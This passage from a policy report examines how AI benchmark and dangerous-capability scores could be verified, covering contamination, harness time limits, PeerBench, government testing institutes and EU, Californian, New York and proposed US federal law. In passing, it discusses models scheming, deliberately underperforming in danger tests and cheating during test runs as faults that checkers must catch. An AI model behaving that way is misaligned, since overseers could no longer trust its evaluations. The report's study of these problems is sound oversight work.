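| Government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and classified information about threats | Credit for finding dangers, but also a need to stay on good terms with developers and ministers | Whatever the law allows; the British institute cannot demand a model |
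| Professional auditor | The records that its engagement covers | Fees, and a reputation that a bad audit could damage | Nothing directly, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion |
| Buyer | Outputs on its own work | An accurate score prevents a bad purchase | Contract terms, if it is a large customer |
| Independent researcher | Outputs, public questions and any open weights | Finding a fault brings attention; a clean result rarely does | Nothing, though publication may force a reply |

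Nobody on this list has all the evidence. To find out whether a private benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, someone has to search that data for the benchmark's questions. Both are secret, and neither the benchmark's owner nor the model's developer will hand theirs over. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality to both parties could run the search and report only the matches.

Buyers have an incentive to judge a result accurately but little evidence to go on. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes has no reason to prefer a flattering score. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, observe that companies already pay for their own testing and human review because benchmarks don't give them enough information. Each company keeps its results to itself, so a hundred buyers may each pay to find the same fault.

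### Putting the burden on the developer

Contamination is the best reason to make the developer responsible. With a closed model, only the developer's staff could find a leak like the one in Soofi S. The developer also chooses to publish the score and earns money from it, so it seems fair for the developer to pay for the checks.

A developer that checks its own score may not look very hard. It could search its training data only for exact copies of the test questions, find none, and truthfully report that it had done the search. The best solution is for the developer to search the data, list every run and keep the transcripts, and for someone else to decide whether that work was good enough.

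An internal audit department could do some of the judging inside the company. Internal auditors examine how an organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board, and banks and listed companies commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a department could do at an AI developer. It distinguishes between audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of how people make decisions.

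The choice matters in the invented test of 50 hacking tasks, where the harness cut off every attempt after ten minutes. An audit of decision-making would confirm that the right committee received the score of 11 and followed the rules. An audit of the systems might confirm that the logs recorded every attempt. Only an audit of the model and its tests would find that the 11 was wrong. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date.

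The cheaper audits can falsely reassure people. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had a risk register and written policies for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known security flaws, which attackers then exploited.

Internal auditors can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company. Outsiders have had to work with partial access. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and made recommendations from documents alone. Documents can show whether staff designed a test well, but not whether they ran it as described. When Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), it had limited access to their internal reasoning for a limited time.

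Outsiders may still dismiss an internal audit because the company is checking its own work. Gomez and colleagues think a mixed team offers the best balance, with a chief auditor inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The most sensitive files can stay with the internal staff. The company also has to stop people from auditing controls they recently helped design.

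Speed is harder to fix, because internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, while major models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. An annual audit would therefore miss roughly two releases in three. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. So an internal audit department is probably better at checking whether a company generally tests its models properly than at checking each score before launch. Gomez and colleagues draw on practice in other industries, not on a trial at an AI company. A board that receives a bad report may also still approve the release.

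### Letting benchmark owners certify scores

A benchmark's owner knows the answer key and the grader, and can run every model with the same harness. The owner can also set conditions, such as accepting only the version of a model that the developer will release. If owners certified scores, developers could no longer choose their own settings, and the secret questions would stay with the people who wrote them.

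A test's owner can favour some models just by choosing the questions. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test whose organisers kept only questions that five selected models had failed. Those five then start at a disadvantage against any other model. In an extreme case, two models each solve half of all possible tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second doesn't. The first scores 100% and the second scores zero, though they are equally good.

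Esposito and Zhang argue that companies have more reason to influence these choices as more money or regulation depends on the score. Suppose a model solves 90% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 75%. If its developer persuades the benchmark's owner to raise the share of coding tasks to 70%, the score rises to 81% without any change to the model. Every question could still be fair and every answer correct, so an audit of individual tasks would find nothing wrong.

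Owners are therefore well placed to certify that a model got a given score under given conditions. Someone else should judge whether the benchmark is any good, especially if a developer has paid for it, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath.

### Open methods and secret questions

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets other people check them, but it also lets developers train on them. Esposito and Zhang built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They begin with what a score contains:

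score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ B)

Here B is the benchmark's validity. Esposito and Zhang mean by this how well it distinguishes between the leading models, which is narrower than whether a result supports a decision. B is the sum of what the individual questions contribute:

contribution = weight × closeness to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

A question contributes most if the best models sometimes get it right and sometimes wrong. It contributes almost nothing if all of them answer it correctly, or if none does. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as developers become able to predict the question, either because it has leaked or because they have trained heavily for that kind of test. Over time, B changes like this:

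B next period = (1 − loss rate) × B now + renewal

The loss rate rises as models improve and as questions become more exposed, so publishing the live questions increases it. Renewal, the value of new questions and other improvements, depends on money, expert writers and how accountable the owner is. Publishing the methods makes the owner more accountable, which Esposito and Zhang expect to improve renewal.

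Suppose B starts at 100 and the owner adds 10 a year. If secret questions lose 10% of their value each year, B stays at 100. If publishing them raises the loss to 40%, B drops to 70 after a year and settles at 25, where the annual loss equals the annual gain. The noise in the scores is then four times as large as at the start. If the owner instead keeps the questions secret but publishes its methods, and this helps it add 12 a year, B rises towards 120.

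These numbers are only an illustration. Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect and do not estimate its size, so their equations clarify the argument but don't show that it is true. Their model also leaves out the main benefit of publishing questions, which is that strangers can find the faulty ones. The errors in FrontierMath show that secret questions need this scrutiny too.

Esposito and Zhang's recommendation still seems right if the owner lets a few people with no stake in the benchmark inspect the live questions. Everyone else would see who runs the benchmark, how they choose question writers and test for contamination, and when they retire questions. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders look for faults the reviewers missed.

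Replacing the retired questions is expensive. As models improve, only harder questions can tell them apart, and few people can write those. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. These workers generally earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This difference suggests that people who can do difficult evaluation work are scarce, but the data come from a single platform and don't show how much a benchmark costs to maintain.

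Benchmark owners will also tend to spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. An owner that receives a fifth of the benefit will stop spending when another £1 would still bring the public £5 of benefit. Esposito and Zhang therefore want public institutes to produce and maintain benchmarks, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test.

### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench that keeps questions secret while they are in use and publishes them afterwards. It works like this:

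1. A contributor writes a private test and a scoring program, and registers a hash of both. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so the contributor cannot secretly rewrite the test later.
2. The server arranges for every registered model to take the test. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
3. The server randomly assigns at least three reviewers. They see a small sample of the questions as images, which are harder to copy, and rate the test from −1 to 2.
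4. The server gives better tests more weight in each model's overall score.
5. When the server retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews. The test never counts towards a new model's score again.

In the full design, contributors and reviewers also pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

Anyone can eventually inspect the questions, which is an advantage over a permanently private benchmark. But some of the rules could let bad tests through. A test's weight is 0.7 times its rating plus 0.3 times its contributor's reputation score, which can reach 2, and the weight can't fall below zero. A test that reviewers dislike, with an average rating of −0.5, still gets a weight of 0.25 if its contributor has the highest reputation score. Reviewers also gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which could discourage the only reviewer who notices a fault from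 reporting it. Wohnig and colleagues present the weighting formula as open to change.

Timing causes a bigger problem. PeerBench's principles call for a sealed test environment, but the prototype sends questions to connections that developers provide. A developer could keep the questions for training, as Binkg suspected MiniMax of doing. People want a score at launch, but Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a new model's first score may therefore be too high until the server retires the older tests.

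The alternative is closer to a school exam. All models take the same unseen test at the same time, and nobody uses it again. This is fairer, but developers have to wait for the next session, and scores from different sessions are harder to compare. The design supports both methods, but the prototype prioritizes immediate scores.

### Outside non-profits as the testers

Another proposal is for outside non-profits to run every benchmark a developer reports. The developer would provide the model about a week before release, and the non-profit would publish the results at launch, flattering or not. It could run each test with both a standard harness and the developer's own, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for GPT-6 Astra. Buyers could then compare models without working out how many attempts each company had allowed. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing neutral body such as NIST or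 MLCommons, or a new non-profit, could host the service, funded by submission fees and public money.

A non-profit that only runs the tests would get a contaminated score just as the developer did, because it wouldn't see the training data. It might also elicit weaker performance from the model than the developer's engineers could. A week would be too short for a thorough study of weapons risk. Under a voluntary system, a developer that dislikes an evaluator can limit its access or stop using it.

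Testing every result may not be a good use of scarce evaluators. A non-profit could run the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, then check the main results in the company's advertising and a few of the others at random. If a launch announcement contains 40 other results and eight are wrong, rerunning five at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one error. If only one is wrong, the chance is 12.5%. Random checks are therefore better for detecting general carelessness than for finding a single error.

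### Testing by the state

A government body with legal power to demand models would have less need to please developers than evaluators who rely on voluntary access. The public already accepts state testing of other products. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing to car testing, in which a US government agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results.

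The best-known government institutes for AI testing also depend on companies' goodwill, and they must please politicians. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls the institute the best-funded body of its kind and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

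Money doesn't guarantee access. The same month, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since confirmed that AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said he was confident this would continue. But he acknowledged that a country relying on others' technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

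The American centre had excellent access to developers' models in May, when it was still called CAISI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also supported testing in classified settings, which most outside evaluators cannot offer.

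By November, the Associated Press reported, the renamed CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was filling in.

The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. But in November it released draft guidance on measuring uplift, so the halt seems to apply mainly to the safety reports. The centre may still be testing models and warning developers privately, but outsiders can't use those results.

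Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the government could weaken findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

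| | Britain's AISI | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million, with another £120 million promised | $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements; no legal power to demand a model | Agreements with developers |
| Main strength | Money and technical staff | Testing of unreleased models in classified settings |
| Main weakness | Depends on foreign companies and, apparently, on the US government | Small budget, no permanent head, few public results |

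Neither institute could or should test every benchmark that companies report. A state has a clear advantage in testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it can compare the model's answers with classified knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't help it check whether a model writes good sales emails.

### Tests without consequences

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object to all of these arrangements. They argue that testing makes people safer only if binding rules allow a bad result to stop or restrict a model. They also argue that testing may do harm. A company can advertise its work with outside evaluators, who keep quiet about their worries for fear of losing access. The public then has to prove that each model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. Testing also draws money and talented people away from campaigning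 for laws.

Defenders of testing reply that evaluators make such laws easier to pass, because a parliament can more easily require companies to use an established testing body than create one during a crisis. The EU and California have also begun to regulate the largest developers, so critics would be wrong to claim that no rules exist. Test results can affect decisions without a law. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Cyber after rating it Critical, and if developers fixed even some of the vulnerabilities AISI found, those tests made their models safer.

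These replies don't fully answer the objection. OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6 Cyber under its own rules, which it can rewrite. An evaluator whose report leads to no action may also do harm if a clean result reassures people who would otherwise demand stronger protection. The critics are right that a check needs consequences, but they haven't shown that testing is useless until a law provides them. Even without a law, a large customer can refuse to pay for an unverified model, and an insurer can refuse to cover it.

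The complaint about the burden of proof suggests that if nobody has properly checked a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer should act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August. The rule will sometimes delay harmless models, but it gives the company a reason to help its checkers. For an ordinary benchmark used in marketing, labelling the score "unverified" is probably enough.

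### Assigning the checks

The table assigns each check first to the party that controls the evidence or the test, then to a verifier with less to gain from a favorable result. The fallback party takes over if the verifier lacks access or does not do the check. This allocation is a proposal, not a description of existing law.

| Check | First responsible party | Verifier | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
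| Record of the model version, harness and settings | Developer's test team | Third-party evaluator, which repeats the test from the record | Benchmark owner, which refuses to list an incomplete score |
| Soundness of the tasks and answer key | Benchmark owner | Subject experts with no stake in the benchmark, who can see the secret questions | Independent researchers, using public and retired questions |
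| Search of the training data for test material | Developer | Professional auditor with access to both the data and the secret questions | Independent researchers, using new questions with new answers |
| Cheating during the run | Whoever ran the test | Third-party evaluator with the transcripts and network logs | Benchmark owner, which repeats the test in a sealed environment |
| Complete list of runs and discarded attempts | Developer's test team | Internal audit, using the company's usage records | Third-party evaluator, which runs the test afresh |
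| Elicitation and deliberate underperformance in danger tests | Developer's test team | Government institute for weapons and cyberattacks; third-party evaluator for other dangers | Developer's board, which assumes that the model has crossed the threshold |
| Isolation of the test environment | Whoever runs the test | Outside security specialist, before the test starts | Developer's board, which postpones the test |
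| Match between the tested model and the released one | Developer | Third-party evaluator, which repeats a sample of tests after release | Independent researchers |
| Whether the score supports the claim made for it | Developer or seller making the claim | Subject experts outside the company | Buyers, using their own work |
| Whether the company followed its own safety rules | Developer's leadership | Professional auditor, drawing on internal audit's work | Government, where it has the legal power |

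## What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union and California already regulate how the largest AI developers assess severe risks, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires anyone to recheck the scores a developer reports, though some of the rules come close. Ordinary advertising law may do more about inflated scores than these laws do.

### The EU's AI Act

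The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking their own models in tests, and to document the results. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties, such as notifying the Commission and reporting incidents. All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

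Article 55 does not mention validity or contamination. A regulator could argue that a developer who never searched its training data for test questions was not working at the state of the art. But the developer could reply that there is no agreed standard protocol for such a search.

The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation methods and results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They do not have to publish their scores. Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That should be enough to repeat a disputed test, but the office would probably have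 to use its separate power to demand information if it wanted to know whether the training data contained the answers.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access for an evaluation or giving misleading information in response to a formal request. A company therefore takes a greater risk by giving a false score in a reply to the AI Office than by giving one in a launch announcement.

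The Commission could not use these powers during the first year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which it could demand information, get access to models or order recalls. Four months later, there were few examples to show how closely it would examine developers' tests. The Act also leaves this to the AI Office's discretion and does not require it to repeat any tests.

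### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice or by other means. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This chapter goes into far more detail than the Act on what makes a test good. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with something less advanced. Appendix 3 sets three requirements for a rigorous evaluation:

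- "Internal validity" means that the result is true in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method.
- "External validity" means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
- "Reproducibility" means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

METR (2025) includes the same three requirements in an example safety framework for developers, along with safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

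The Code's glossary suggests ways to demonstrate internal validity: using large enough samples, repeating the test under different conditions, inspecting the model's outputs closely, and keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings. The Code therefore covers contamination only as an example, so a signatory could demonstrate validity in some other way, or run a simple search for shared wording that would have missed the reworded questions in Soofi S.

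The rules on elicitation are firmer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimize both weak elicitation and deception by the model, and must match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. A test that stops after ten minutes would be hard to defend if attackers could spend days on the same task with good software.

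Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the kinds of access these evaluators should get, including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code also mentions relevant training data, test sets and past results that evaluators may need. With this access and information, an outsider could check the developer's score for contamination. But the Code requires outsiders only to evaluate the model, which they can do with a new test, without looking at the old results. The Code also leaves developers and evaluators to decide how much access is adequate in each case.

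The requirement for outside evaluators has two exceptions. One applies when a developer has made reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and failed. Evaluators were already struggling to keep up with releases in 2026, so this could happen fairly often.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. Suppose a new model is much better at hacking than the previous one, but the developer's harness cuts off its attempts and both models score 11 out of 50. The faulty score then helps exempt the new model from the outside evaluation that might have exposed the fault.

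Before release, signatories send the AI Office a report on the model with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five random transcripts would include an example of cheating only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Five samples are useful for understanding a test, but too few to confirm its score.

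### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework. According to the official summary on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national, international and industry standards.

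SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it will judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and to follow that description. The law does not prescribe a particular test. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by reporting that.

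The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue under these provisions, and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

This ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, so an inflated score for writing code or summarising documents would usually fall outside it. It also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly relied on a broken test could use this defence, but it would be harder to use for one that skipped obvious checks, because the developer would have to show that its statement was reasonable as well as sincere.

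### California's optional verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply and what standards they must meet.

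Applicants will have to name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and these must take into account misleading audit reports, poor records and conflicts of interest. Approved organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. These requirements should help a buyer choose a competent verifier.

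However, SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire a verifier, or to have an audit as a condition of developing or running a model in California. The law still gives them a modest reason to choose an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. An insurer or a large customer might also ask for an audit once the state has published a list of approved verifiers.

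A companion bill on the registration of AI auditors, AB 1405, became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An early version would have created an enrolment process for auditors and set minimum standards for audits under other state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Rules of this kind set who may carry out a legally required audit and how, but they apply only when another law requires the audit.

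### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. According to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), it created a state office to oversee developers of the most capable models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. As in California, developers report on their own tests, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to check them.

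In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state would test models too. More than 80 scientists will work with a new centre at Binghamton University, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, they will study questions including whether people can manipulate a model, get dangerous results from it or use it to compromise someone's privacy.

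Engadget points out that the centre can study only what companies make public. It has no right to test unreleased models or to see a company's training data and transcripts. It could still write new questions to check whether a high-scoring model also does well on those, or repeat a published test on the released model. That would have been enough to expose the problem with Llama 4's rank on LMArena. But a dangerous model would already be in use by the time the centre tested it, and if the system card were incomplete, the researchers would have to guess the original settings.

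Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, goes further on paper by calling for annual audits from 2028. These audits could catch many of the errors that disclosure misses if auditors examine the transcripts and scoring programs, but they will catch few if auditors check only whether the company followed its safety plan.

These state laws could still change or lose their force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal law overrides some state AI laws. None of the main federal attempts to override state laws over the past year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic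 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. Congress does, so the main federal bill matters even to companies that already comply with state law.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets three levels of duty, each adding to the one before.

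| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publishes a transparency report with each new model and reports serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publishes and follows a safety framework and pays for an annual outside audit |
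| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hires a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The annual audit would give an outsider access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but it is meant to establish whether the developer has complied with its own framework. A company that followed its own rules after the faulty hacking test could pass, because the audit report is not required to address whether the score of 11 was right.

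The licensed verifier would have the broader job of judging whether the framework, the monitoring of risks and the response to them were adequate. The bill does not require it to repeat or check any particular test, though a careful verifier could read the transcripts and discover that the test had cut off every attempt. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access and certify that its report left out nothing material.

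One provision might let the government order a recheck of a developer's score. It would allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Those findings are probably the verifier's, because the bill defines an "assessment" as a verifier's review of the developer's framework and practices. But the bill also uses the word more loosely for developers' own assessments, so an official who wanted to recheck a score could argue that the provision allows it. Even on that broader reading, the official would not have to order a recheck.

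The bill would also ban knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in transparency reports. "Knowingly" sets a high bar, because a developer that never searched its training data could not have known that leaked answers had raised its score. The bill would make outside checks a little easier, though, by requiring machine-readable reports to "facilitate verification of model claims". The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a false report left online for 30 days could in principle cost $30 million.

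The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give outside findings far more force than they have under the state laws, but only in the most extreme cases.

None of this was law in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and went to two House committees the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the wider package of AI bills might get a floor vote in December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation. Any bill that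 has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

Trahan was already rewriting the bill, which as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary of this change on 19 November, but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

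At least one company that would have to pay for outside audits supports them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews. OpenAI could probably afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival, so its support is not necessarily a sacrifice. Still, audits are more likely to stay in the plan as it is rewritten if a leading developer doesn't oppose them.

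### The White House Accord and Britain

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might check test results, but the accord is voluntary, and nobody can go to court if a company gives its auditor too little access or stops using one. The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that tells customers or investors it is keeping its promises under the accord when it is not may be breaking the laws against deception.

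Britain has no law that specifically requires developers of frontier models to test them, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. British consumer law is stronger. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. This power could cover an inflated score in an advertisement for a chatbot subscription, but it would apply much less naturally to a low score on a weapons test in a system card.

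### Advertising and securities law

In the United States, the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It distinguishes boasts, such as "the best model we've ever made" (mostly a boast), from factual claims that someone can test, such as "79.7% on MATH". A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If its advertisement refers to test results, it needs evidence at least as good as the advertisement implies.

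So a company can break the law by publishing a correct score if it had no reasonable basis for the score when it published it. None of the AI laws in force puts the burden on the developer so directly. For Reflection 70B, a regulator could have asked what evidence the makers had when they published their scores, without first proving what the model could do. It is debatable whether a single benchmark run is a reasonable basis, but a company that ignored known faults in its evaluation would struggle to show that it had one.

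The FTC has already used this law against an inflated accuracy figure. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found an accuracy of only 53%. The agency alleged that Workado had presented the tool as suitable for many kinds of writing, although its developers had prepared it to classify only academic text. This was a failure of external validity, and the FTC did not need an AI law to act on it. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

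Texas has already imposed something close to a duty to explain or verify an advertised score, though only on one small company. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed either to explain what its advertised metrics meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor measure the product's performance and keep its advertising consistent with the findings.

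US securities law also protects investors by banning materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, which had claimed that its AI system for drive-through orders removed the need for staff to take them. In fact, people were still helping with the great majority of orders. The same reasoning could apply to a misleading benchmark score if a reasonable investor would care about it. A two-point drop on one of 40 benchmarks would probably not matter enough, but a false claim that the company's main product leads the market might.

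The Workado, Pieces and Presto cases did not involve a frontier model or a public benchmark, so they show only that the law could apply to one. The remedies may also be too weak to worry a large developer. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order or rule that already applies to it. Small sellers of AI tools are easier targets than companies with large legal teams and technical defences about prompts, tools and the number of attempts.

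A rival developer could also sue, because US law lets a company claim damages if a competitor's false advertising has hurt its business. The rival would have to prove that the score was false or misleading and that it lost sales as a result. The court could order the developer that published the score to hand over transcripts, lists of runs and perhaps parts of its training data. Independent researchers cannot demand this evidence, and few buyers could afford the lawsuit. But developers have a good reason not to sue one another, because the rival's own scores would then come under scrutiny.

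### Testing two wrong scores against the law

A short time limit in the hacking test produced a score of 11 instead of 26. A developer that had signed the EU Code would have broken the Code's elicitation rules by setting that limit, but someone would have to notice. The AI Office could find the fault by asking for more transcripts, and an outside evaluator might get a higher score on its own test. In California and New York, the developer could publish the 11 in good faith and still meet its reporting duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might discover the time limit while examining the developer's risk monitoring, though the annual audit could easily miss it.

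Suppose leaked answers raise a model's coding score from 60 to 70, and the company uses the 70 to sell subscriptions. The AI laws would do little, because the claim has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If the company didn't know about the leak, its liability under advertising law would depend on whether it had checked carefully enough to have a reasonable basis for the 70. Nobody has tested in court whether this requires searching the training data. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company had found the leak and kept advertising the 70.

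Neither wrong score would automatically lead to a review under the rules in force. The table shows where the law requires an evaluation without also requiring that the result be verified.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Duty to evaluate | Duty to verify the evaluation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No; the AI Office may test a model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
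| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, with rules on validity and elicitation | Partial: outsiders run their own tests, with two exceptions | None of its own; fines come from the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, as the developer's own framework describes | No | $1 million per violation |
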